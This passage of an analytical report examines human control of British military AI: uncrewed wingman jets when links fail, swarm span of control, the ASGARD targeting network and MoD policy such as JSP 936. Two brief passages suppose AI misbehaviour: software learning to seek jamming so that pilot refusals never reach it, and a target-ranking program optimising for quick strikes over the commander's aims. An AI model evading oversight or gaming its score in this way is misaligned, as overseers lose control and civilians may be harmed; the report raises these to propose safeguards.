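4. **20.09:** Jamming cuts her off from both jets, which can still exchange data with each other.
5. **20.12:** Headquarters tells her that a friendly patrol has entered the box. She cannot pass this on.
6. **20.14:** The battery, which had switched off and moved, transmits again from beside a village.

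If a commander had authorised the armed jet before take-off to attack any radar of that type in the box until 20.20, it would have fired at 20.14, beside the village and perhaps near the patrol. The software would have identified the radar correctly and obeyed every limit. A perfect test record would not have prevented the mistake, because the circumstances that made the limits reasonable had changed and only the pilot knew about the patrol.

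If the jet had no authority to fire without the link, it would fly back towards the pilot until contact returned, and she would call off the attack. The raid would then have to wait or face a working battery. If the aircraft always turned back, the enemy could also remove it from the fight with a jammer alone. This is a serious military objection, and it will push commanders to give the aircraft more authority in advance.

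A short time limit on attacks after contact is lost would partly solve the problem. A battery that moves at 20 miles an hour can be anywhere within one mile of its last position after three minutes, an area of about three square miles. After nine minutes the area is about 28 square miles and is more likely to contain a village or a patrol. A commander could allow an attack only on a position that the pilot has checked, and only within three minutes of losing contact. That would have prevented the shot at 20.14. This limited authority would be useful in far fewer missions than the broad one, because it keeps the decision close to what the pilot knew.

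The jets could do other useful work without a missile. If the sensor jet carried a jammer, it could go on disrupting the battery's radar while the bombers passed, and a mistake would probably do less harm. Before take-off the commander would therefore need to settle:

- **Movement:** where each jet goes if the link stays down, besides the usual limits on area, height and fuel.
- **Jamming:** which radars the jets may jam while out of contact, and when they must stay silent.
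- **Weapons:** no authority, or authority against one checked position with an early expiry.
- **Succession:** which other crews may take control, and how the jets verify that an order is really theirs.
- **Reconnection:** whether the jets wait for fresh orders when contact returns, since the old ones may be out of date.

A commander on the ground probably gives this authority hours earlier, working from forecasts. That commander has authorised any shot taken after the link fails, and the pilot can at most observe it.

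Lost links also create a risk of goal divergence. Developers might train the software in a simulator where it is scored on radars destroyed and simulated pilots sometimes refuse a shot. If the software may fire when it is out of contact, it could learn to fly where jamming is strongest, because refusals don't reach it there. On a display, this would look like ordinary radio failure. Testers could check whether the link fails more often after a refusal than after an approval. A simpler safeguard is to ensure that losing contact never gives the aircraft more freedom to fire.

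### Whether "wingman" describes the relation

The RAF's glossary marks "loyal wingman" as an "Outdated term". Luke Pollard, the defence readiness minister in July 2026, preferred "guardian angel" and "attack dog", according to Aviation Week's *Royal Air Force's CCA Program Will Be 'Attack Dog' For Crewed Fighters* (2026). A human wingman flies beside a leader, protects them and follows their plan. Pilots rely on wingmen for several things, which the published trials cover very unevenly.

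| What a leader trusts a human wingman to do | What uncrewed or AI-flown aircraft have done in published trials |
|---|---|
| Fly close without colliding | The X-62A closed to within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16, with safety pilots aboard |
| Carry out a broad order | One YFQ-44A did so for an F-22 pilot, in simulated combat |
| Fire when told to | A Ghost Bat fired at a target drone after another crew authorised it |
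| Notice a threat the leader has missed | Not reported in these trials |
| Object to a bad plan | Not reported in these trials |
| Take over if the leader is shot down or loses radio contact | Not reported in these trials |

StormShroud does not fit any of the rows because its published tests did not pair it with a fighter. At the end of September 2026, even the American programme had not yet fired a live missile from its other uncrewed jet, the FQ-42, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*.

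Pilots trust a wingman when the radio fails because of the qualities in the last three rows. A human wingman who saw the radar beside the village could guess that the leader would no longer want the attack. The two would have trained together and would know how each other reacts under pressure. An uncrewed aircraft could do the first three jobs very well, and outfight its leader in a simulator, without having any of the qualities in the last three rows.

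The word "wingman" also fits the tiers badly. A flight leader may have to risk a wingman's life but does not class the wingman as acceptable to lose, whereas an uncrewed aircraft is useful largely because its commander can class it that way. "Attack dog" is in one respect a more accurate image, because a handler has to judge before releasing the dog whether it will obey out of earshot.

### Cost, workload and the single cockpit

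The RAF's best argument for uncrewed aircraft is that commanders can send them where they would hesitate to send a person. Air Chief Marshal Sir Harv Smyth, head of the RAF, adds that AI does not black out in hard turns or tire on a ten-hour mission. He proposed the motto "autonomy, not flesh" in an article summarised by the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg (2026) in *Britain's Next Fighter May Be the Air Force's Last Crewed Aircraft*. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2026), in *The British Air Force Enters the Age of AI*, reported that he expects Tempest to be Britain's last crewed fighter and uncrewed combat aircraft to start flying in British airspace in 2027. He also insists that people will keep responsibility for military decisions. Pilots' fatigue and blackouts are good reasons to let software fly, but they do not settle who decides to fire when the software is out of contact.

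In the strategy, the RAF expects these aircraft to cost about a tenth as much as crewed ones, but concedes that high-end uncrewed systems cost about as much as more capable crewed aircraft. The total cost also depends on how often aircraft are lost. A £10m jet lost on one mission in 20 would cost £500,000 a mission in losses, while a £100m fighter lost on one in 500 would cost £200,000. A fair comparison would put both on the same dangerous mission, where the crewed fighter would be lost more often than usual and each loss could kill its pilot. The RAF's argument is therefore strongest for missions too dangerous for a crew and weaker for routine ones.

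Pilot workload is harder to assess because the published account of the F-22 test gives no measure of it, and the pilot directed only one aircraft. If three aircraft each needed two eight-second exchanges a minute, these would take 48 seconds of every minute, leaving 12 for flying and fighting. Tasking by intent should reduce the number of exchanges, but it also leaves the pilot knowing less about what each aircraft is doing when one needs her help, a problem Bainbridge described with automation.

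The remaining objection is that the arrangement puts many decisions in one person's hands. An interviewee told FlightGlobal that Tempest's role was like that of a quarterback, the player who directs an American football team's attack. He said a pilot was needed because nobody could yet guarantee what AI would do, but imagined a later formation of three uncrewed Tempests and one crewed. An enemy who shot down the crewed aircraft would remove the only person present, and that aircraft's transmissions to the others might help the enemy locate it. Four pilots would also have more chances than one to notice the village. The RAF could reduce the danger by letting crews in other fighters or a radar aircraft take control, but only if their links survive the jamming that cut off the first pilot.

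## Drone swarms and the Digital Targeting Web: teams under pressure of speed

A fighter pilot directing three uncrewed jets has little attention to spare, and the British Army wants its people to direct far more machines than that. It also wants them to decide faster than the enemy, which limits how long they can think before acting.

### Span of control

In 2016 Dstl and the defence company QinetiQ tested how many uncrewed systems one operator could actively manage. In JCN 1/18 the UK Ministry of Defence reports that operators coped with four or five, provided that none needed concentrated attention. They could keep watching video from four aircraft circling over areas of interest. An operator flying one aircraft through difficult terrain while avoiding threats was fully occupied and unintentionally ignored the other systems. Army doctrine similarly limits commanders of people to five subordinate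 groups.

According to the same passage of the note, operators can control 80 or more aircraft if the swarm appears to them as a single entity. DCDC took that figure from a 2004 paper on large drone teams. The figure of five comes from a different experiment, and nobody measured a jump from five to 80 with the same operators and task.

If an operator controls aircraft individually and each needs ten seconds of attention in every 50, five aircraft would fill the operator's time and 80 would need 16 operators. Group command removes most of that work, because an order to search a valley takes about as long to give to 80 aircraft as to five. The operator must still deal with what the aircraft find. If each one comes across something doubtful every 20 minutes, a swarm of 80 would produce four doubtful cases a minute. At 20 seconds each, these would take 80 seconds of every minute, so the operator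 would have to get help, ignore some cases or let the software settle them.

The operator gains a wider span but gives up control of individual aircraft and much of the knowledge that came with it. Software decides which aircraft goes where. If the display shows a valley as 95 per cent searched, the operator may never learn that an aircraft with a dirty lens searched the woods there. The behaviour of one aircraft is also a poor guide to the behaviour of the swarm, because each aircraft reacts to its neighbours. The figure of 80 applies to moving aircraft around, because an operator who had to approve an attack by each of them would again be handling cases one at a time.

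### Eight drones, commanded as a group

British trials have so far used much smaller swarms. In the first phase of its Software Defined Swarms demonstrator, Dstl tested two industry designs, one from BlueBear, which belongs to the Swedish company Saab, and one from the Disruptor Group, a consortium of British companies under Applied Intuition. The project gave the Army a test bed of eight drones, which Army operators now fly. They have completed eight weeks of experiments and plan more in 2026 and 2027.

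Operators commanded the drones as a group, on tasks such as surveillance and reconnaissance. Dstl does not mention weapons in its announcement. It says the same technology could also run ground vehicles or boats.

With eight aircraft, the doubtful cases in the example above would take only eight seconds of every minute, so a trial of this size would probably not reveal the overload that a swarm of 80 could cause. Dstl reports no workload scores or error rates. It also reports no comparison with an operator controlling the same eight drones one by one, which would most directly measure the gains and losses from group command.

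At a trial in Texas in March 2026, a single operator controlled a more varied group that included sensors, uncrewed vehicles, target-marking devices and ground-launched missiles, according to Dstl (2026). Ten supplier teams took part. The machines exchanged short messages in a common format, Assured Intent Messaging, which Dstl designed to work over poor links and to avoid errors caused by converting between formats. The arrangement should save time, but it could also give one person work that a drone operator, an analyst and a gunner might otherwise share, leaving nobody else to question a doubtful identification.

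### ASGARD and the Digital Targeting Web

Project ASGARD is the Army's attempt to find targets and hit them sooner and at longer range. It consists of a network and software to which the Army can connect many kinds of sensor and weapon. Rozouvan (2025), in *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed*, gives its sequence as sense, identify, weapon, decide, effect. A drone, radar or soldier reports something. AI identifies it, ranks it against other targets and suggests a weapon. Somebody then decides, and the weapon strikes.

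The Digital Targeting Web is the wider network that will do this across all the services. ASGARD is the Army's contribution and Project BOYD the RAF's, according to Pollard (2026), in *Military Intelligence*. The programme has moved quickly by the standards of British procurement:

- **October 2024:** the Ministry announces ASGARD, and awards contracts three months later.
- **May 2025:** the Army tries a prototype in Estonia, with 850 soldiers connected by smartphone.
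- **January 2026:** the Ministry names 26 companies that will develop the decision software over four years, as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026).
- **March 2026:** Royal Marines use the Digital Targeting Web in Norway.
- **May 2026:** a corps headquarters, which commands two or more divisions, uses ASGARD on a disused platform under Charing Cross station in Exercise Arrcade Strike.
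- **2027:** the web is due to cover the armed forces, while upgrades to ASGARD continue until 2029.

The government promised the Digital Targeting Web more than £1bn in the UK Ministry of Defence's 2025 announcement, *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*. According to Rozouvan, the Defence Investment Plan adds £1.8bn, of which £740m will connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. At least £17bn more should follow between 2030 and 2035 for the web and the data network beneath it. ASGARD itself receives far less, with about £50m last year and the same expected this year, according to LA.lv's *Britu militāristi ar mākslīgā intelekta palīdzību izspēlējuši Krievijas uzbrukuma NATO scenāriju*, a Latvian article that relays Bloomberg's reporting.

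The Army and its suppliers have made several claims about the time saved. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, made the most striking ones in a speech to a land warfare conference (Walker, 2026, *Chief of the General Staff*). New Atlas' *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* repeats a figure from ARX Robotics, which makes two ground robots that the Army linked to ASGARD in Kenya.

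| What became faster | Before | After | Where the claim appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digital targeting chain | "hours or even days" | "seconds or minutes" | An unnamed officer, in Rozouvan |
| A corps planning cycle | 72 hours | 1 hour | Walker |
| Planning one counterattack | About 3 days | 2 hours | LA.lv |
| Targets a corps attacks in a day | 24 | About 240 | Walker |
| Targeting cycle with ground robots | Not given | Ten times faster | New Atlas |

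These figures measure different things, and only the first and last rows concern the time from detection to strike. The second and third rows probably describe much the same saving, but one gives the reduced time as one hour and the other as two. None of the claims includes a measure of whether the faster decisions were right.

### Where a person approves

ASGARD currently keeps a human in the loop. *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* (Drone Wars UK, 2025) quotes an account of the Estonian trial in which software passed targets to another program, PRIISM, which handled legal review, estimates of civilian harm and the choice of weapon. The article also cites a newspaper report that ASGARD could technically run without human oversight, and that insiders did not rule out doing so if ethical and legal considerations changed.

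*UK’s Project ASGARD plots next steps following live trials in Estonia* (Breaking Defense, 2025) cites unnamed defence sources who described a future version of ASGARD. It would detect targets and choose weapons by itself, then cue helicopters, jets or drones to attack on final confirmation by commanders "on-the-loop". That description is inconsistent, because commanders who have to confirm an attack are in the loop. The difference matters most when commanders are busy or cut off, because a strike can then go ahead without their response only if they are on the loop.

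Walker describes an AI headquarters "where humans increasingly get to say yes or no". Ministers put it more cautiously. Pollard (2026), in *Defence*, told Parliament that AI in targeting does not diminish the requirement for robust human judgement, and the Ministry's 2022 policy requires human involvement appropriate to the weapon and its use. Walker's and the ministers' accounts can both be true of the same headquarters, since a person who says yes or no may be exercising judgement. But that person may also be agreeing to a list with no time to check the basis for it.

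### The argument from speed

Ian Blair, a technical adviser on ASGARD, gives the case for speed in Soldier's *Underground op at Charing Cross* (2026), an article in the Army's own magazine. If an enemy needs five minutes to find and kill British soldiers, he says, "we have to do it in four". The Army can't make its people or weapons move much quicker, so it has to speed up the process. Taken further than Blair takes it, the argument runs like this:

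1. When two forces are hunting each other, the one that completes its targeting cycle first is more likely to survive.
2. Software cuts the time for identifying a target and matching a weapon to it from hours to seconds. It does much less for the flight of the weapon or for the speed at which a person reads and thinks.
3. Human approval therefore takes up a growing share of the cycle, until it is the slowest step that anyone can still shorten.
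4. A force that shortens approval gains an advantage, and its opponent has to do the same.
5. Approval shrinks to a few seconds for each target, or moves earlier, so that an officer authorises attacks on a type of target before one has appeared.

Consider an invented example. An enemy rocket launcher stays where it is for eight minutes after a drone first sees it.

| Step | Without ASGARD | With ASGARD |
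|---|---|---|
| Identify the launcher | 25 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Choose a weapon and check for civilians | 30 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Officer approves | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Weapon flies to the target | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Total | 64 minutes | 10 minutes |

The officer's five minutes make up 8 per cent of the slower cycle, so hurrying them would gain nothing. They make up half of the faster cycle, and the launcher escapes with two minutes to spare. An officer who decides in three minutes will hit it. The enemy then learns to move after five minutes. The software and the weapon's flight take all of that time, leaving none for approval.

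The pressure in step three is real, at least against moving targets, but step five does not follow, because there are other ways to save time. A weapon circling one minute from the launcher would leave the officer three minutes. The force could also launch a weapon that can turn back, and let the officer decide during its flight. If the weapon needs a positive order to complete the attack, the officer gains nearly four minutes and remains in the loop. However, a jammer can then prevent the attack, just as it can send a Typhoon pilot's uncrewed aircraft home.

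The race in step four also gives neither side a lasting lead. If both forces cut a minute from their approvals, each is as exposed to the other as before, and both check their targets less carefully. Either side would still be at a disadvantage if it stopped alone, so the argument is hard to resist from inside a headquarters.

### Replies

Most targets do not have to be attacked within minutes of discovery. Bridges, depots and headquarters buildings stay put for days or years. DCDC noted in 2018 that a force that identifies a target quickly may do better to study the enemy's network and wait until it can strike with decisive advantage. Walker joked that if planning took one hour instead of 72, he did not know what his staff would do with the other 71. They could use some of that time to check targets, and even a ten-minute check on a target would add little delay.

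Commanders may instead use the time saved by faster targeting to attack more targets. At ten minutes each, 24 targets a day take four hours of an officer's time, while 240 take 40 hours. One officer who had to approve all 240 in a 12-hour shift would have three minutes for each. Five officers working eight hours each could give every target its ten minutes, and UK Defence Journal's *British Army runs NATO corps HQ in London tube station* reports that up to 500 people staffed the headquarters under Charing Cross. A commander can therefore relieve most of the pressure from the number of targets by assigning more staff, but that would not give officers longer to decide on a target that vanishes in five minutes.

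Extra approvers would not notice every kind of error. According to the Army's magazine, ASGARD can reduce 1,000 images of important targets to the 20 that matter. If developers had scored the ranking program on strikes per day, it might have learned to favour targets that are quick to strike. Each of the 20 might be a lawful military target that every officer would be right to approve, while the bridge the corps commander most needed to destroy was ranked 21st. Someone would have to compare the whole day's strikes with the commander's plan to notice that the program was optimising for a different goal.

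Another reply is that officers can give approval earlier. An officer who spends half an hour at noon deciding whether a stretch of open ground contains only enemy forces may exercise more judgement than one who gets ten seconds for each vehicle. Early approval is safe only while the facts it relied on remain true. If a civilian vehicle crosses the area at random once every four hours on average, the chance that at least one enters during a one-hour authority is about 22 per cent. For a ten-minute authority, the chance is about 4 per cent. Shorter authorities require more checks, but each check covers a whole area, so one officer could keep up even if targets appeared every few seconds.

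Air Marshal Suraya Marshall, deputy head of the command responsible for the Digital Targeting Web, expects decisions to be made earlier and closer to the fighting. In *Keynote address* (Marshall, 2026), she says that compressed timescales will require commanders there to make decisions "at the edge". These commanders may know the ground better than a headquarters does, but they have less time and fewer lawyers to advise them.

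Fast systems on opposing sides can also trigger each other's responses, as automated traders did in the 2010 Flash Crash. Two networks could widen a border incident if each fired in response to the other's counter-attacks. The military danger is, if anything, greater, because an exchange can halt all trading and cancel trades afterwards, but no third party can halt two armies or reverse a strike.

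Human approval does little to restrain escalation if each officer sees only one target, because each response may look justified on its own. An hourly limit on strikes, beyond which a senior commander has to decide whether to continue, would restrain it more. One side could adopt this limit alone, but it would be risky for a force under heavy attack, so it suits the first hours of a crisis better than a war already under way.

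### What Ukraine and the exercises show about speed

British officers base much of their case on Ukraine. Marshall says both sides there have attacked communications, command posts and data links, often faster than people can follow, and that forces retrain targeting algorithms within hours or days. Walker says the war has "absolutely validated" the Army's approach. Both were defending their own programmes to a professional audience, and neither compared strikes that people approved quickly with strikes that they approved slowly.

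Marshall's best example, in which engineers change an algorithm after every contact, concerns the speed of adapting software between engagements. This slow, skilled work may well decide who wins, but it does not show that an officer should have ten seconds instead of five minutes to approve a strike. Frequent changes also weaken the evidence that a system deserves trust. Walker says ASGARD changes every eight to twelve weeks. Each major update may require hundreds of new trials to establish how often the new version fails, and a force that retrains its software overnight will not have time to run them.

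Exercise Arrcade Strike tested the speed of a headquarters more than the quality of its decisions. Staff worked for three weeks on a simulated Russian attack, handling about ten terabytes of data a day and coordinating about 100,000 troops. They planned the counterattack in two hours. The published accounts do not show whether the plan was better than one staff would have produced in three days, or how often officers rejected the software's proposals. LA.lv reports that British officers conceded that conditions in a real war could be much harder. After the Estonian trial, the Estonian division's commander, Major General Indrek Sirel, said in a video shown at the Army's own launch event that ASGARD had improved his troops' awareness and sped up their handling of data.

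US forces used AI to help select targets in their 2026 strikes on Iran and struck 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to Computer Weekly. One strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Computer Weekly reported that it killed at least 165 people, while Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* put the toll at at least 157. Most of the dead were children. The site had been part of a naval compound until 2016, and Amnesty International and The New York Times suggested that US forces had relied on old information. Nobody has confirmed that AI chose the school, or what checks people made. The Pentagon had not published its investigation more than six months after announcing it.

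The strike is therefore not proof that AI made the error. It is a strong example of an error that speed does not correct, because a fast network delivers outdated records as quickly as current ones. There was also no need to hurry, because the target was a building that had stood there for years.

The Army could measure the effect of time pressure at its next headquarters exercise. It could plant outdated records among the proposed targets, give three groups of officers ten minutes, three minutes and 30 seconds per target respectively, and count how many planted errors each group caught.

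## Context-appropriate human involvement: the policy since 2022

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement that accompanied its AI strategy that June, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. An officer with ten minutes to check a target and an officer with 30 seconds are both in the loop, and British policy does not specify how much time either must have.

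The Ministry wrote that human involvement "could mean some form of real-time human supervision" or control through operating limits that people set in advance. So a person may satisfy the policy by watching a swarm and being able to stop it, or by marking its operating area on a map before take-off, even if contact is then lost. The Ministry kept its earlier position that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any.

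In the same document, the Ministry makes human-machine teaming its "default approach to AI adoption", with a footnote to JCN 1/18. Its stated reasons are that teaming is effective, uses resources well, is easy to integrate and makes problems easy to deal with. One exception is protecting a ship from hypersonic missiles, for which the Ministry expects to need defences that open fire faster than any person could react. People would decide beforehand when to switch the system on and what it may shoot at.

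### The five principles

The Ministry also adopted five ethical principles for all its AI, from office software to weapons. It developed them with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, and consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months.

- **Human-centricity:** project teams assess the good and bad effects on everyone the system touches, including the targets of an attack.
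- **Responsibility:** identified people answer for what the system does, and have defined means of controlling it throughout its life.
- **Understanding:** the people involved understand the system and its outputs well enough for their own role.
- **Bias and harm mitigation:** those responsible act in advance against unintended harm, including harm that appears after the system learns or moves to a new use.
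- **Reliability:** the system is demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

For weapons, the second principle is probably the most demanding. The senior person responsible for a system's risks should not accept the system unless satisfied that they can control it in proportion to those risks, which gives them grounds to refuse a weapon before anyone uses it. The Ministry also recognised that software that filters information for decision-makers can blur who is responsible, a concern DCDC had raised in 2018.

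An AI Ethics Advisory Panel helped write the principles. Its members included academics, a director of the campaign group Article 36, and Roly Walker, now the head of the Army. The panel has no power to make decisions, and it had played no part in the Ministry's policy on autonomous weapons or AI safety when the policy came out.

### JSP 936 and dependability

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, turned the five principles into instructions for project teams. A Joint Service Publication is a rulebook for the whole department. Staff have to comply with rules worded with "must" and consider those worded with "should". The Ministry issued the rules internally before it released Part 1 to the public that November, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024).

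JSP 936 defines dependability as how far the user can rely on the "safe, secure and correct operation of the system" in a given context, which includes the task, the surroundings and the people involved. It sets no scale for dependability. The more a user relies on a system, the more confidence the team needs in it, and the risk owner judges whether the evidence is good enough. This definition is better than the four factors in JCN 1/18 because it is based on how the system performs rather than how operators feel about it.

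A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed for. The Ministry accepts that AI will be unreliable outside that domain and will sometimes fail inside it. Teams must therefore also limit what the system can do, for example by area, time or function.

JSP 936 also relates the British standard to "meaningful human control", the phrase more common in international debate. In 2022 the Ministry had combined the two ideas when it opposed weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". In 2024 it wrote that its policy rests on meaningful human control "exercised through context-appropriate human involvement", which makes involvement the means of achieving control. The change is useful because a person can be involved without controlling anything, and a reviewer can now object on that ground. But the Ministry does not define "meaningful", so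 each project has to argue that its own arrangements are enough.

The section of JSP 936 on "Human/AI Teams" includes much of the older human factors work. Teams must involve users in design and testing, analyse how they have divided functions between people and machines for every mode and level of autonomy, and show that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. The Ministry wants training to help users calibrate their trust, including difficult cases in which the team has to return to manual methods. For military equipment, JSP 936 relies on the existing human factors process, although according to a footnote neither that process nor its standard specifically addresses AI.

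### Who has to approve

Every use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which combines how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The rating determines who has to approve that use.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, one of the Ministry's two most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that covers the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves large investments |
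| Moderate or minor | The service or organisation that owns the project, which may delegate the decision |

AI that uses force gets "special attention", as do novel and contentious uses. The Ministry's central AI policy unit must see such projects when the risk warrants decisions at the most senior level. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

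Each service and agency must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure the organisation has the right processes and sends the Second Permanent Secretary an annual statement with evidence. The officer does not test or certify anything.

### One weapon from concept to approval

Suppose the Army wants a small drone that circles over an area for up to 40 minutes, recognises rocket launchers and dives on them. Jamming often cuts the link to the operator, so the Army would like the drone to attack without waiting for confirmation. The weapon and its numbers are invented, but the steps follow JSP 936 and the 2022 policy.

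1. **Concept.** The rules apply as soon as anyone proposes to use AI. The team takes legal advice, finds out who its Responsible AI Senior Officer is, and assesses the ethical risk. It does not look the drone up in a list of forbidden weapons, because the Ministry keeps no such list. In its view compliance depends on how a system does something, and hardly ever on what it does.
2. **Dividing the work.** The team analyses two modes. In the first, an officer confirms each attack by video. In the second, the officer chooses the area, the time limit and the type of target, and the drone attacks alone. The team has to show who is accountable in each mode and how that person controls the result.
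3. **Conditions of use.** The team limits the drone to open farmland, in summer, by day, in a box of four square kilometres for no more than ten minutes at a time. It decides that at most one attack in 200 may hit anything other than a launcher.
4. **Data.** Developers train the software on images of launchers and farm vehicles. Some of the images go to a separate team, which uses them to check the result independently.
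5. **Trials.** If the drone completes 600 realistic attacks without an error, the team can be 95 per cent confident that it meets the target. The team must also test the edges of the permitted conditions, such as dusk or a half-hidden launcher, and show that the drone behaves safely beyond them, perhaps by giving up when it sees snow.
6. **Legal review.** Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the government has to determine whether international law would forbid the weapon in some or all circumstances.
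7. **Rating.** Assessors might call an unrestricted version critical and the restricted version major. The drone then goes to a defence-wide committee instead of the Second Permanent Secretary.
8. **Handover.** The Army's Responsible AI Senior Officer has to understand the risk and accept it. If the Army later retrains the software or wants to use the drone in towns, the team must test it again and look again at how people control it.

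Step seven has a weakness, because the UK Ministry of Defence bases the approval level on the risk that remains when the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". The main safeguard is an officer who checks the box for civilians before opening it. If officers in a busy week reuse yesterday's box, the real risk is closer to critical, but a lower level of the department has approved it. The team could test for this before the rating by adding a refugee column to the map data in some trials and counting how many officers notice it. JSP 936 does not prescribe such a test, although its rules on testing with users allow one.

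### What has happened since

*Laying the Groundwork* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2025) is the first public account of how this works in practice. It summarises the senior officers' first annual statements. Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, had nominated an officer. More than half had introduced guidance or training in AI ethics, and a few were not yet using AI. The Ministry called its implementation "formative" and said it was still turning policy into practical guidance for particular uses.

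Every statement mentioned the same shortage of people qualified to develop, buy or check AI. This shortage matters a good deal for the approval process, because a committee can only weigh evidence that someone competent has collected. According to the Ministry, organisations that cannot judge what they are buying risk poor quality, duplicated work and tools that nobody uses. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the American think tank CSIS, makes a similar diagnosis. It accepts that recent reforms have made British procurement faster but doubts that they deal with what is specific to AI, and it recommends a market in independent assurance as well as better-informed buyers.

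The Ministry concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. The evidence is the organisations' own accounts of themselves. The Ministry did not publish how many systems it had rated, how many had reached the top level, or whether it had halted any. Outside scrutiny continues through the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which had met three times by June 2022 and ten times by October 2025, but its members advise on policy and do not approve systems.

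Outsiders also cannot see how a system gets its rating. Part 2 of JSP 936, which contains the ethical risk assessment toolkit, is not available to the public, "although this may change", according to *Supporting Resources*, part of a set of AI ethics playing cards made with Dstl. There may be good security reasons to withhold worked examples, but the case for keeping the criteria for "major" and "severe" secret seems weaker, since they decide whether a civil servant, a committee or a minister is accountable for a weapon.

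On paper, Britain already has some of the mandatory testing that War on the Rocks called for, because JSP 936 requires tests across the permitted conditions and after retraining. But in a cover note the Ministry describes the document as an "ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet meet it to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. It also lets teams adapt requirements that their AI cannot meet, if they manage the extra risk. This is a sensible way to introduce new rules, but it means that nobody outside the Ministry can tell which systems have passed the tests and which only have a plan to.

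In February 2026 the government began a review of the rules on uncrewed and autonomous systems, which it said must be "fit for the current era of threat", according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. JSP 936 promises a review at least every two years, which set a deadline of November 2026, and the Defence Investment Plan had promised a new framework for dependable AI that June. The central standard has survived so far. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, which relays a report from December, says Luke Pollard restated the standard in Parliament when he announced that Britain had joined the UN consensus on preparing a new instrument, whose legal form is still open.

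### Attempts to make the standard usable

Most of the research on this problem spreads human control over the whole life of a system instead of leaving it all to the person at the trigger. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) proposes combining meaningful human control with limits built into the design and oversight throughout the system's life. Boardman and McNeish at Dstl had already worked out a more detailed version, most of which has a counterpart in JSP 936. The Ministry requires monitoring in service and separate data for training, testing and independent checking, and it tells teams to consider failures that spread from one system to another.

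JSP 936 leaves a gap around nominal control, where a person is present but cannot really affect the outcome. It covers fairly well whether the person understands the system, but not how many seconds they have to act or how often they have changed the result. Both are easy to measure in a trial, and a project that reported them would give its approvers firmer evidence than an assurance that the involvement suits the context.

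The Dstl-backed playing cards are meant to bring the research to people who will not read papers. One card, *Principles into Practice*, sets three proposals by the researchers Roff and Danks on trust in autonomous weapons beside the matching parts of JSP 936. The proposals are better training for operators, designs they can understand, and continuous evaluation. The cards have the modest aim of prompting discussion in project teams, and the Ministry recommends them.

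Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity of the military* points out that AI used in war forms part of a joint system of human and machine thinking, so controlling it is much more complicated than controlling a fleet of tanks. If the software has already chosen what an officer knows about a target, counting the officer's decisions will overstate human control. As a partial answer, teams should, under JSP 936, identify what other sources of information an operator has, to gauge how much the AI influences the decision. This check would show heavy AI influence on an officer whose sources all pass through the same software, which may be true of some approvers in a fast targeting network.

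### Why ministers refuse a fixed minimum

Campaigners want a rule that every weapon must meet, and Drone Wars' *Killing By Code* calls the present wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". Ministers and officials have given several reasons for leaving the wording open.

The first reason is that limits set early would be arbitrary and soon out of date, since the technology moves quickly. The UK Ministry of Defence compares AI to electricity, which planners make safe in each design rather than restrict in advance. Another reason is speed, as with the ship and the hypersonic missile. Officials also doubt that countries could agree on what full or partial autonomy is, and expect that new technology would let people get round any agreed definition. The UK government's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* adds that states committed to peace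 need to embrace AI to maintain stability.

Al Carns, the armed forces minister in May 2026, gave the last reason when he told the Financial Times that Britain must be able to take the human out of the process when necessary, because its adversaries will not accept the same limits. According to the Greek site ot.gr, which reported the interview, he thought this was consistent with government policy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported, on the same debate, that officials were considering whether to lift a requirement that people always choose the targets.

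Carns may well have been right about the policy, because it contains no such requirement in the sense most readers would give it. A weapon that picks out an individual launcher already complies if a person has set the area, time and type of target. The wording is loose enough that a minister can propose removing the human and still describe his proposal as existing policy. Westminster Brief's *Autonomous weapons systems* records that when an MP asked in June 2025 whether the regulations were adequate, Pollard replied that compliance with international humanitarian law was "absolutely essential". That law binds Britain whatever its adversaries do, and it applies to the result of an attack, but it does not prescribe a particular role for the operator.

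The case against requiring a single form of human involvement is strong. A rule that a person must approve each shot would forbid the ship's missile defences, yet it would permit an officer to approve 240 targets in an hour without looking at any of them. The speed argument is a much weaker objection to a minimum standard for the limits on a weapon's use. The Ministry could require every weapon that attacks without confirmation to have a maximum area and duration for its type of target, with its authority to attack lapsing when either limit is reached. A ship's missile defences might have a wide area and several hours, because almost nothing flying at five times the speed of sound is civilian. A drone hunting vehicles among farms might have ten minutes. These limits would go out of date, but the Ministry already plans to revise JSP 936 every two years and could update them then.

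### When the system is better than its approver

The standard deals well with very capable machines whose tactics people may be unable to judge, because control exercised before the machine is used counts as human involvement. The bounds in JSP 936, like the limits on the uncrewed aircraft in the air combat example, do not depend on anyone judging those tactics.

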